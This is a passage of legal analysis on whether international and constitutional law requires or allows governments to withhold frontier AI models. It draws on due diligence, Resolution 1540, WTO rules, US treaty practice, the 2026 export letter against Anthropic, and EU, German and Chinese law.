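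The covenant helps her because it doesn't confine a state's duties to its own territory and it refers to international assistance and cooperation. It also doesn't list national security among the permitted reasons for limiting the right. Under Article 4, limitations must be set by law, must be compatible with the nature of the right, and may serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society". China would have to argue that keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers promotes the general welfare, which would be much easier for a model that writes malicious code than for one that reads X-rays.

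However, the covenant requires states to realise its rights progressively, with the resources they have. Governments have generally not accepted that cooperation obliges them to give a particular technology to a particular foreigner. At most, the patient could object to an arbitrary ban. Even that objection is unlikely for now, because China has proposed leaving web and API use uncontrolled and licensing open releases automatically.

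### Harm that starts on a state's territory

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about the mines, and did not warn the ships. According to the Court, a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

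Later cases developed this into a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. A state that regulates properly doesn't breach this duty merely because harm occurs. Roughly, a claimant must show that the state knew or should have known of the risk, that the potential harm was serious, and that the state failed to use means reasonably available to it.

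The Court's most demanding account of the duty is its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court called the standard stringent, given the scale of the threat, and required states to regulate private companies. A state may breach its duties by, among other things, licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production. Much of the harm from oil comes when somebody else burns it, often in another country. A state that lets a developer publish model weights is in a similar position, since the damage occurs when somebody else runs the model.

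The analogy is limited because states have accepted a duty to prevent environmental harm for decades, and the Court could rely on an exceptionally strong scientific consensus in its climate opinion. Governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists for computer networks. France, Germany and Japan accept one, but the United Kingdom stated in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended voluntary norms under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools.

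The duty, if it exists, applies quite differently to the two ways of releasing an attack-capable model. Suppose a criminal in state C uses a model hosted in state A to attack a hospital in state B. Much of the attack's computation happens in A, which makes the case close to *Corfu Channel*. Once A learns of the attack, the duty would require it to act, and ordering the developer to close the criminal's account takes almost no effort.

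If the developer publishes the weights, the criminal can run the model in C, and the only conduct in A is the earlier publication. B would have to argue that A should have foreseen serious harm and prevented the release, which would extend *Corfu Channel* much further. The established rule therefore applies less clearly to this kind of release, even though it is harder to reverse. B's argument is stronger if government testers in A had watched the model complete such attacks and A did nothing. It is weak if the testers disagreed about what their results meant.

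Even where the duty applies, it seldom requires complete withholding. A could instead require tests before release, early access for defenders, identity checks and account monitoring. It might also have to warn B of a known danger, as Albania should have warned the destroyers. Due diligence would require A to refuse access only if none of these measures could reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

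### Resolution 1540 and the importance of a list

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including states that never joined the weapons treaties. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons, and must make it a crime to develop the weapons or help others do so. They must also maintain "appropriate effective" controls, including export controls, over related materials.

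None of this covers a model that can only attack computer networks. Even if an attack made a factory leak chlorine, the model would not become a chemical weapon, though the attackers might be guilty of other crimes.

The resolution may cover the weights of a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. It defines "related materials" to include technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers that technology or a state has put it on a national control list. The unenforced American rule of January 2025 put certain weights on such a list. If China adopted its draft catalogue, a listed model that could help to design a biological weapon would probably count as related material.

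The government would then have to control exports of that model effectively, but it could do so by licensing vetted buyers. The ban on support is stricter and doesn't depend on a list. A government that gave the model to a group it knew was trying to make a pathogen would break the resolution, even if its export rules allowed the transfer.

### Supplying tools for computer crime

The Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe drafted and the United States has ratified, requires its parties to punish people who supply tools for computer crime. The UN Convention against Cybercrime contains nearly the same offence. States including China began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

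Under the Budapest Convention, supplying a program is an offence only if the program is designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crimes, such as breaking into a system or damaging data. The supplier must also act intentionally and without right, and intend that somebody use the program for such a crime. The convention expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting computer systems.

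A company that releases a general model capable of network attacks would almost certainly not meet these conditions. It designed the model for many purposes, and knowing that some users will commit crimes is different from intending that they do so. Someone who retrains published weights to steal passwords and sells the new model on a criminal forum would meet them, because that person has adapted the model for crime and intends customers to use it that way.

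The conventions therefore require states to prosecute some suppliers, but not to keep general models off the market. The United States has narrowed even this duty by reserving the right not to apply the offence to programs made mainly to damage data or disrupt systems rather than to break into them. The Chinese draft would go well beyond the conventions by banning exports of certain technology for generating malicious code, whatever the exporter intended.

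### When one rule forbids what another requires

Suppose state A has put a model's weights on its export control list because the model gives real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The model is also very good at finding flaws in networks. A hospital in state B wants to buy a copy of the weights on a drive and run it on its own computers, because B's law forbids it to send patient data abroad. A refuses every export licence. Both states belong to the WTO. B complains that the refusal breaches Article XI of the GATT, and A replies that resolution 1540 requires it.

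Lawyers would first check whether A can comply with both rules, because they presume that states do not mean to contradict themselves. Resolution 1540 requires effective controls, not a total ban. If A could safely license a vetted hospital, perhaps for a version without the biological knowledge, the resolution wouldn't require the refusal, and A would have to defend the refusal under the GATT's ordinary exceptions.

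If weights leak so easily that no licence condition would be effective, the conflict is real and A prevails. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over obligations under any other agreement, and the International Court of Justice has applied this rule to binding decisions of the Security Council. The GATT independently leads to the same result, because a separate paragraph of its security exception allows members to act on their Charter obligations for international peace and security.

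Human rights are somewhat harder to override. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that courts should presume the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Resolution 1540 lets each government choose its controls, so A should choose those that interfere least with the right to information. That could mean letting a foreign researcher who lives in A use the hosted model with its biological functions blocked, even though A refuses to give anyone the weights.

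Now suppose the model can attack networks but has no useful information about pathogens. Resolution 1540 no longer applies, and A can rely only on the disputed duty of due diligence, which has no special priority over trade law. Between A and B, a specific treaty rule would normally prevail over a general customary one. A would do better to argue that the ban fits an exception within the GATT, either the security exception or Article XX, which covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. Under Article XX, A would have to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough and that it was not discriminating arbitrarily between countries. A licence for vetted hospitals would again be the obvious alternative to the ban.

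A new AI treaty that required A to refuse would, as the later treaty, generally prevail over the GATT where the two conflict, but only if B had joined it too. Otherwise, A would still owe B everything it had promised under the GATT. Similarly, under the WTO's guidance as Jaffe describes it, members that restrict trade under environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol must still justify the restrictions under a WTO provision. The draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence would face the same problem, because parties would be expected to refuse AI chips to states that don't join, and chips are plainly goods.

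The Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds from financing rebel armies, bars participants from trading rough diamonds with countries outside it. In 2003 participants obtained a WTO waiver that suspended the relevant GATT rules for those restrictions. The parties to an AI agreement could ask for a similar waiver, but they would need the consent of states they meant to exclude, because WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus and otherwise by a three-quarters majority.

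## Constitutional limits on who may commit a state and interpret its commitments

Even a waiver from every WTO member would settle only what governments owe one another. A president who had promised other governments to withhold an AI model would still need authority under domestic law to make the developer comply. A president bound by no treaty would need the same authority, because being free to act under international law does not give an official power over a company. Constitutions also determine who may make such a promise and who may later change its meaning.

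### Four kinds of American promise

The US Constitution sets out one procedure for international agreements, in which the president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Presidents and Congress have developed three other procedures.

| Kind | Who must agree | Effect inside the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Federal law, but courts apply it directly only if its terms call for that | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
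| Agreement made with Congress | The president and a majority in each house | Whatever the statute behind it provides | Interim agreement on offensive missiles, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Little beyond the president's own constitutional powers | Settlement with Iran over the American hostages, 1981 |
| Political commitment | The president or officials | None | San Francisco Declaration, 2026 |

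Richard Nixon signed the first two examples in Moscow on the same day, so the subject of an agreement does not determine its form. But under a 1961 arms control law, the president needs a treaty or a statute to oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. If Trump and Xi turned their Shenzhen understanding on military AI into a binding agreement, Trump might have to take it to Congress.

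Executive agreements give the president few new powers over companies. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran, although no statute expressly allowed it, because Congress had long accepted settlements of that kind. In 2026 the Court called that case "exceedingly narrow". If Trump promised Xi in an executive agreement to withhold a certain model from everyone, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would still need a statute to fine a developer for releasing it.

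A political commitment gives officials no new powers. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report the more important ones to Congress, but Congress doesn't vote on them.

### Treaties that need a statute

A treaty is self-executing if courts can apply it without further legislation, and many treaties are not. Police in Texas never told José Medellín, a Mexican who was later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review his case and 50 others, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they didn't have to. The United States had agreed in the UN Charter that it "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments, but the majority read this as a promise that Congress and the president would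 act. Bush could not make the judgment binding on state courts by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

Suppose the Senate approved an AI treaty under which each party "undertakes to ensure" that hospitals in the other countries can use its best models for defence. A hospital in Toronto could not enforce that promise in an American court unless Congress passed a law or the treaty clearly gave the hospital a right to sue. A treaty that prohibited the release of model weights would also need a law from Congress making the release a crime, because prosecutors can't charge a developer with breaking a treaty.

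Even with a statute, courts may interpret a broad prohibition narrowly. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals at the home and on the car of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose definition of a chemical weapon covers almost any harmful substance used for a non-peaceful purpose.

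In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that Carol Anne Bond's conviction under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention could not stand. Six held that Congress must clearly indicate if it intends to make a local assault a federal weapons offence, and that it had not done so in this law. The other three thought the law plainly covered what Bond did, but that Congress had no power to go so far.

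A law implementing an AI treaty might forbid anyone to use "any AI capability for breaking into computer networks". Prosecutors who used it to charge a jealous husband for asking a chatbot to guess his wife's password could meet the same resistance. That resistance would help a developer who published model weights for the whole world much less, because the six justices wanted to protect the states' ordinary responsibility for local crime, and worldwide publication is not local.

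### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the lasers it did not name

The longest American dispute over whether a treaty permits what it does not mention began with a television interview. It concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles. Each could have two sites, at least 1,300 km apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, according to NTI. They later reduced this to one site each.

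In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that might use lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on *Meet the Press* that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons if they were based on new physical principles. Until then, American governments had publicly taken the opposite view.

Four provisions mattered:

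- Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
- Article III prohibited deployment except at the permitted sites.
- Article V prohibited the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
- Agreed Statement D covered systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created them, the two sides would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty.

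No provision named space lasers. Supporters of the traditional reading took the word "currently" to show that interceptors, launchers and radars were examples from 1972, so Article V covered whatever replaced them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only the components the negotiators knew. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) defends this broader reading with its best textual argument, that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if the articles already covered future technology.

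| Activity | Traditional reading | Reading of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing a laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing a laser in space | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deploying either | Forbidden unless the parties amended the treaty | Forbidden unless the parties agreed on limits |

The traditional reading was the better one. Agreed Statement D still served a purpose under it, confirming that a fixed laser on land, which a party could lawfully test, could not be deployed without a new agreement. The broad reading would also have had the odd result of banning tests of an old-fashioned interceptor in orbit while allowing tests of a far more powerful laser there. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, and the Soviet government both rejected the broad reading. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise: the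 administration considered the broad reading justified but would keep its research programme within the traditional one.

In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, raised a constitutional objection to reinterpreting the ABM Treaty. Nixon's officials had told senators in 1972 that the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based lasers, and the Senate had approved it on that understanding. Nunn argued that if a later president could discard that explanation and keep the treaty, the Senate would have consented to terms it had never been shown. The administration replied that such explanations bound a president only if senators had generally understood them, clearly intended them and relied on them.

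Both sides searched the secret negotiating record for support. A senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Sofaer and Nunn each believed the record helped his case, and that using it had "resolved nothing". Congress was more effective when it used its control of spending. In late 1987 it limited funding for missile defence tests to a programme that followed the traditional reading.

The Senate then used the next treaty to settle the principle. In May 1988, it voted 93 to 5 to approve the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. At Senator Joe Biden's urging, it attached a condition that the United States must interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. That shared understanding depends first on the text and then on what the administration authoritatively told the Senate about it. A president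 who wants a different interpretation needs either a statute or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

Reagan ratified the INF Treaty but protested that a Senate condition could not alter the Constitution's division of powers. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, written before the hearings, urged the Senate to make clear whether its actions would bind only the president or Moscow as well. A foreign government is not bound by a condition it has not accepted. A president can therefore hold an interpretation that is correct between the United States and Moscow, yet violate the Senate's condition by acting on it.

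This matters when a president treats a treaty's silence on a point as permission. Suppose that, at the hearings on the imagined treaty capping training at 10^26 operations, an official told senators that the cap would also count operations spent on improving a finished model. Even if the text did not say so, a later president could not easily adopt the opposite reading. The same would apply if an official had promised that allies would keep their access to American models. If a president departed from such a statement, other governments would have no claim based on the hearing, but the Senate would have been misled.

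It's less clear who would enforce such a condition. American courts tend to leave disputes of this kind to Congress and the president, so senators would probably have to withhold money or refuse consent to the next treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how Bill Clinton's administration argued that a memorandum naming the former Soviet states that would succeed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not amend it, and so did not need the Senate's consent. The Senate used its leverage over a different treaty, attaching a condition that required Clinton to submit the memorandum, but he left office without doing so.

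President Clinton restored the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty without first asking the Senate. The control the Senate had won over the treaty's interpretation did not enable it to stop him.

None of these controls applies to the AI instruments of 2026. The San Francisco Declaration and the understandings with Beijing never went to the Senate, so no official explained them at a hearing and no senator could attach a condition. The administration that signed them can reinterpret them, and foreign governments would have to rely on the text and whatever they had been told.

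### Methyl bromide and decisions made abroad

When legislators approve a treaty, they can read its text but not the decisions that an international body will make under it years later. AI agreements would depend on such decisions because a fixed list or threshold quickly becomes outdated.

*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, is the closest American precedent. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. The parties could still permit whatever amount was needed for uses that they agreed were critical. In 1997 they decided that new production for these uses would be acceptable only if existing stocks were not enough. In 2004 they set quantities for the United States for the following year:

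| Quantity for 2005 | Metric tons | Share of the 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Total critical uses | 8,942 | 35% |
| Limit on new production and imports | 7,659 | 30% |
| Remainder, to come from stocks | 1,283 | 5% |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted these figures in a regulation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the conditions attached to them. Companies held stocks beyond the 1,283 tons, and NRDC said users should draw those down before anyone made more. The Clean Air Act required the agency to keep its exemptions consistent with the Montreal Protocol, and NRDC considered the parties' decisions part of that protocol.

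The judges disagreed. They treated the protocol's clause on critical uses as an agreement to agree later, and the decisions that followed as political commitments between governments that an American court could not enforce against an American agency. If the decisions had been law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body whose output neither house had passed and the Senate had not approved. The judges thought this would raise serious constitutional problems, so they read the statute to avoid them.

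The court did not hold that such a delegation is unconstitutional, and it did not prevent the agency from following the parties, as the agency had done with both quantities. The ruling's weakness is that the protocol did more than promise further talks. It banned the pesticide and made the parties' agreement the only way around the ban, so one could just as well say that the Senate had approved both the ban and a method for relaxing it.

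### Could an AI council bind an American agency?

Suppose the United States has joined an agreement with a training ceiling of 10^24 operations, and the agreement's council later lowers the ceiling to 10^23. An American developer then trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations. Whether the developer has broken American law depends on how Congress implemented the agreement.

If the statute itself sets the ceiling at 10^24, the developer has done nothing illegal, though the United States may be in breach of the agreement. If the statute tells the Commerce Department to set a ceiling after considering the council's decisions, the developer is bound once the department issues a rule with the new number. Commerce already does this with export controls, writing the lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement into its own regulations. A statute could also prohibit training above "the ceiling in force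 under the agreement". This would save time, but a court that followed *NRDC v. EPA* might well refuse to read it as covering a number that Congress had never seen.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes the second design safer. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telephone companies to fund service in poor and rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the amounts. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its taxing power to the commission, which had then given it to the company. The Supreme Court rejected both claims by six votes to three, because Congress had given the commission adequate guidance and the company only made recommendations that the commission could reject.

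An international council could presumably play the same advisory role if an American agency made the final decision. But the Universal Service Administrative Company is subordinate to the commission, while no American authority would control a council in which China had a veto. The draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for mid-sized training runs. A statute that made an American company's rights depend on a Chinese official's approval would test the limits of delegation in a way that neither case did.

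Supporters could point out, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh did in *Consumers' Research*, that courts give Congress more freedom to delegate in foreign affairs and national security. This argument is strongest when Congress delegates to the president, who has his own constitutional responsibilities in those fields, and weakest when it delegates to foreign officials.

### What the tariff ruling decided

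In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. IEEPA lets the president respond to a declared emergency that has its source largely abroad, including by acting to "regulate" imports and exports of property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump had relied on the word "regulate" to claim a large new power to impose tariffs, which he applied to most imports.

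They reasoned from ordinary meaning and context. Congress gives many agencies the power to regulate, but the government could not name another statute in which that power included taxation. The other verbs in the clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", don't concern raising revenue either. Because the clause covers exports as well as imports, the government's reading would have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

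In the ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. He considered it significant that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that it is not binding precedent. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine.

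The Supreme Court's ruling also left the president's emergency power over exports intact, since IEEPA expressly lets him "prevent or prohibit" them. AI developers could therefore still face export restrictions under that power.

### Did a statute authorise the June letter?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on the Export Control Reform Act and the military-intelligence rule, not IEEPA, and it raises four separate legal issues.

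The model is probably an item that the department may control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit because they are themselves the technology. But the regulations define technology by reference to a controlled product, and lawyers at Mayer Brown point out on Mondaq that the letter did not identify any such product whose development or use required the models.

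One phrase in Section 4817(b)(1) helps Lutnick, because it mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as one kind of interim control. But the controls are for emerging and foundational technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process.

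Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, need no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That doesn't seem to address whether the government had identified the technology, which is required even if a letter needs no sign-off.

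The letter is weakest on whether remote use is an export. A deemed export to a foreigner inside the country requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Fable 5's customers saw only its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the bureau's 2016 decision that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

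The government could reply that customers can distil the model, and so obtain much of the technology, by asking it enough questions. But engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly exclude that version. It would be odd to treat access to a chatbot as a release because customers could laboriously copy it, when the rules don't treat ordinary software that way.

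Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Some of the answers might be controlled technology if, for instance, they contained information needed to develop tools for attacking networks. This avoids the problem of release, since the customer receives the answer. But it supports a ban only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted every answer, including harmless ones about cooking. He would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the company disputed.

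Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds nothing new in the use of a private letter, since the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters. The problem is the letter's breadth. The military-intelligence rule covers specific exports, and even if the risk of front companies justified going beyond China and Russia, a ban on every foreigner is hard to describe as a control on specific exports.

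The tariff ruling gives challengers some help with these issues. The justices refused to stretch "regulate" beyond its usual meaning, and a court could treat "release" the same way. Roberts's suspicion of previously unnoticed powers also fits the letter well, but only three justices endorsed it. And the majority thought tariffs differed in kind from the powers Congress had listed, whereas the Export Control Reform Act does grant the power to require export licences, so the dispute is about how far that power extends.

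Under the existing statutes, Lutnick's letter probably exceeded his powers over ordinary remote use. A legally stronger letter could have covered model weights everywhere, but hosted access only for users linked to the listed military intelligence services.

No court has said so. Legion, the customer that had sued, dropped its case within days of the government lifting the controls, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The suit would have faced another obstacle, because the act exempts most decisions made under it from the normal law on judicial review. A company can still argue that an official acted wholly outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a desperate last pass in football.

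Kessler told the committee that companies now knew from the episode that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in Trump's executive order. A developer that doubts the bureau's authority may still choose to follow the procedure, since Anthropic lost 18 days of sales because of the letter and no judge ever examined it.

### Other powers the government could use

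IEEPA would avoid some of these difficulties. It covers transactions involving foreigners' property interests, not only technology exports, and the Treasury has already used it to stop some cloud services to Russia. But according to the Harvard Law Review, it is a weaker basis than export control law, mainly because it does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The president would also have to declare an emergency or rely on an existing one. If Trump had used IEEPA, the dispute would have been about the meaning of "informational" instead of "release", with no obvious gain for the government.

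Congress could settle the matter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by the time the bureau acted on its own. The bureau's rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This departs from the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds that the rule appears to claim wider authority under the same statute, and notes that the bureau had earlier supported the bill as if it needed new legislation.

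The November rule still has a firmer legal basis than the June letter. An American chip in a Malaysian data centre is an exported item, and the government has long attached conditions to how buyers use such items. By contrast, a model in Virginia does not leave the country when a Canadian asks it a question. The rule does share one peculiarity with the letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign government may therefore have to ask several departments how the United States will interpret its own powers next year.

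### Germany: a court that polices the limits

In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new strategic concept, which provided for crisis operations beyond the defence of members' territory. The NATO treaty of 1949 contained nothing about such operations. The German government agreed to the concept without asking parliament, and the parliamentary group of the left-wing PDS challenged the decision in the Federal Constitutional Court. Under Germany's constitution, parliament must pass a law to approve any treaty that regulates the country's political relations. The PDS argued that the leaders had in effect made a new treaty.

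The court ruled for the government in November 2001. It found that the concept was not a treaty, because the leaders had not meant to bind their states in law, and that it did not change the existing treaty. Governments may develop a treaty through later practice and political documents, but they need parliament's consent again if they go beyond the programme it approved. The court also held that Germany may belong to such an alliance only if the alliance serves peace.

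Sofaer would have liked much of this ruling, because the court gave the government considerable room to adapt an old treaty. But a minority party in Germany could take the dispute to judges, who decided it and defined the limit, whereas Nunn had to rely on hearings and budgets. A later German government could expect the same scrutiny if it used an AI testing treaty to justify, for example, refusing all exports of models. As a second safeguard, parliament must approve each armed deployment abroad, but no similar vote would apply to withdrawing a model.

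### The European Union: who may speak for exports

Germany cannot decide freely on exports, because trade policy belongs exclusively to the EU. National security, however, remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The two overlapped when Germany refused a German company a licence to sell a furnace to Libya because the furnace might serve the Libyan missile programme. In *Werner* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice held that a restriction on exports is a matter of trade policy even if its purpose is security, so member states may restrict exports only to the extent that EU law lets them.

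EU law leaves member states considerable control over exports. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets a common list of controlled items, but national authorities issue the licences. A member state may also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did with some chip-making machines in 2023. The Netherlands could probably require licences for the weights of a Dutch model in the same way. The regulation defines an export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. This is wider than the American notion of release, though a customer who receives only a model's answers can argue that nobody has made the software available to her.

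This division complicates promises to other governments. A treaty requiring its parties to refuse AI exports would need the EU's participation, normally with the European Parliament's consent, and would also need the member states' participation if it covered defence. The EU's internal rules apply to political commitments too. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not approved it. The Commission would therefore need the Council's approval to sign the San Francisco Declaration alongside Germany and the Netherlands, even though the declaration is non-binding.

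### China: few outside checks

Under China's treaty law of 1990, the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratifies important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves most others. The constitution has no general rule on whether courts may apply a treaty directly. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires that treaties not contravene the constitution and that carrying them out not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Another government could reasonably worry that the second requirement tells Chinese officials to put security first, even though the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach.

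China's ministries can prohibit or restrict exports without a new vote in the legislature under the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade, which are the legal basis for the draft catalogue of October 2026. The Export Control Law of 2020 also allows temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items, and countermeasures against states that abuse their own controls. Chinese companies can comment on a draft and may contest some individual decisions, but courts don't accept suits against generally binding rules or acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

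Beijing therefore doesn't face the dispute over statutory wording that Lutnick invited, and an agreement with Washington would face fewer domestic obstacles in China than in the United States. The agreement would also have fewer defenders in China. If a Chinese ministry later decided that the agreement allowed anything it didn't mention, no opposition party could sue as the PDS did, and no senator could hold up the next treaty.

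## Constitutional rights of developers and users

Even if a treaty requires an official to refuse access to a model and a statute authorises the refusal, a court can overturn the refusal for violating someone's constitutional rights. In the United States, the rights most likely to matter are free speech, fair procedure and equal treatment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects similar interests but has its own test for limiting them.

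### Treaties and constitutional rights

In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits, and later courts have accepted this principle. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England in 1953. An agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try soldiers' families, and one convicted her without a jury. The Supreme Court held by six votes to two, with those four justices in the majority, that the government could not try a civilian in this way for a capital crime in peacetime.

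*Boos v. Barry* (1988) applied to speech the principle that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Washington, D.C., had banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they brought its government into disrepute. Countries have a treaty duty to protect the dignity of the embassies they host, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because that duty did not exempt it from the usual tests for restricting speech. A treaty against publishing model weights might help the United States show that it had a serious reason for a ban, but judges would still review whether the ban was constitutional.

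The EU's leading case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets, as the UN's rules required. Nobody showed him the evidence or heard his side. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges reviewed only the EU law that carried out the Security Council's decision, not the decision itself. In a second case in 2013, the court required at least one of the reasons for a listing to have adequate factual support.

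A government can therefore have a treaty obligation that its own courts will not let it meet. Drafters can reduce that risk by allowing for constitutional limits in the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state that admits inspectors at short notice may take account of its constitutional rules on searches. An AI agreement could similarly require each party to restrict the release of weights "as far as its constitution allows", but this would put a heavier duty on governments whose courts rarely stop them.

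### Is access to a model speech?

The First Amendment forbids the American government to abridge the freedom of speech. A developer or user who relies on it against a restriction on a model could argue as follows:

1. Computer code is speech.
2. Model weights are code.
3. A model's outputs are speech.
4. Users have a right to receive speech.
5. Therefore a restriction on the weights or on access to the model restricts speech.

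The first premise comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him by two votes to one. It treated source code as expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to answer to a court. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

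In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor in Ohio, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. A federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court also held that the government may regulate what code does when somebody runs it, if the regulation passes a moderately demanding test.

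Comparing weights to a musical score is a weak analogy, because no programmer can read two trillion numbers and learn an idea from them the way a musician reads a melody. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which makes publication look more like scientific communication. A court might therefore protect a university that shares weights with its paper, yet see little expression in the sale of the same file to a bank. Whether weights are expressive hardly matters for a hosted model, because customers never receive them.

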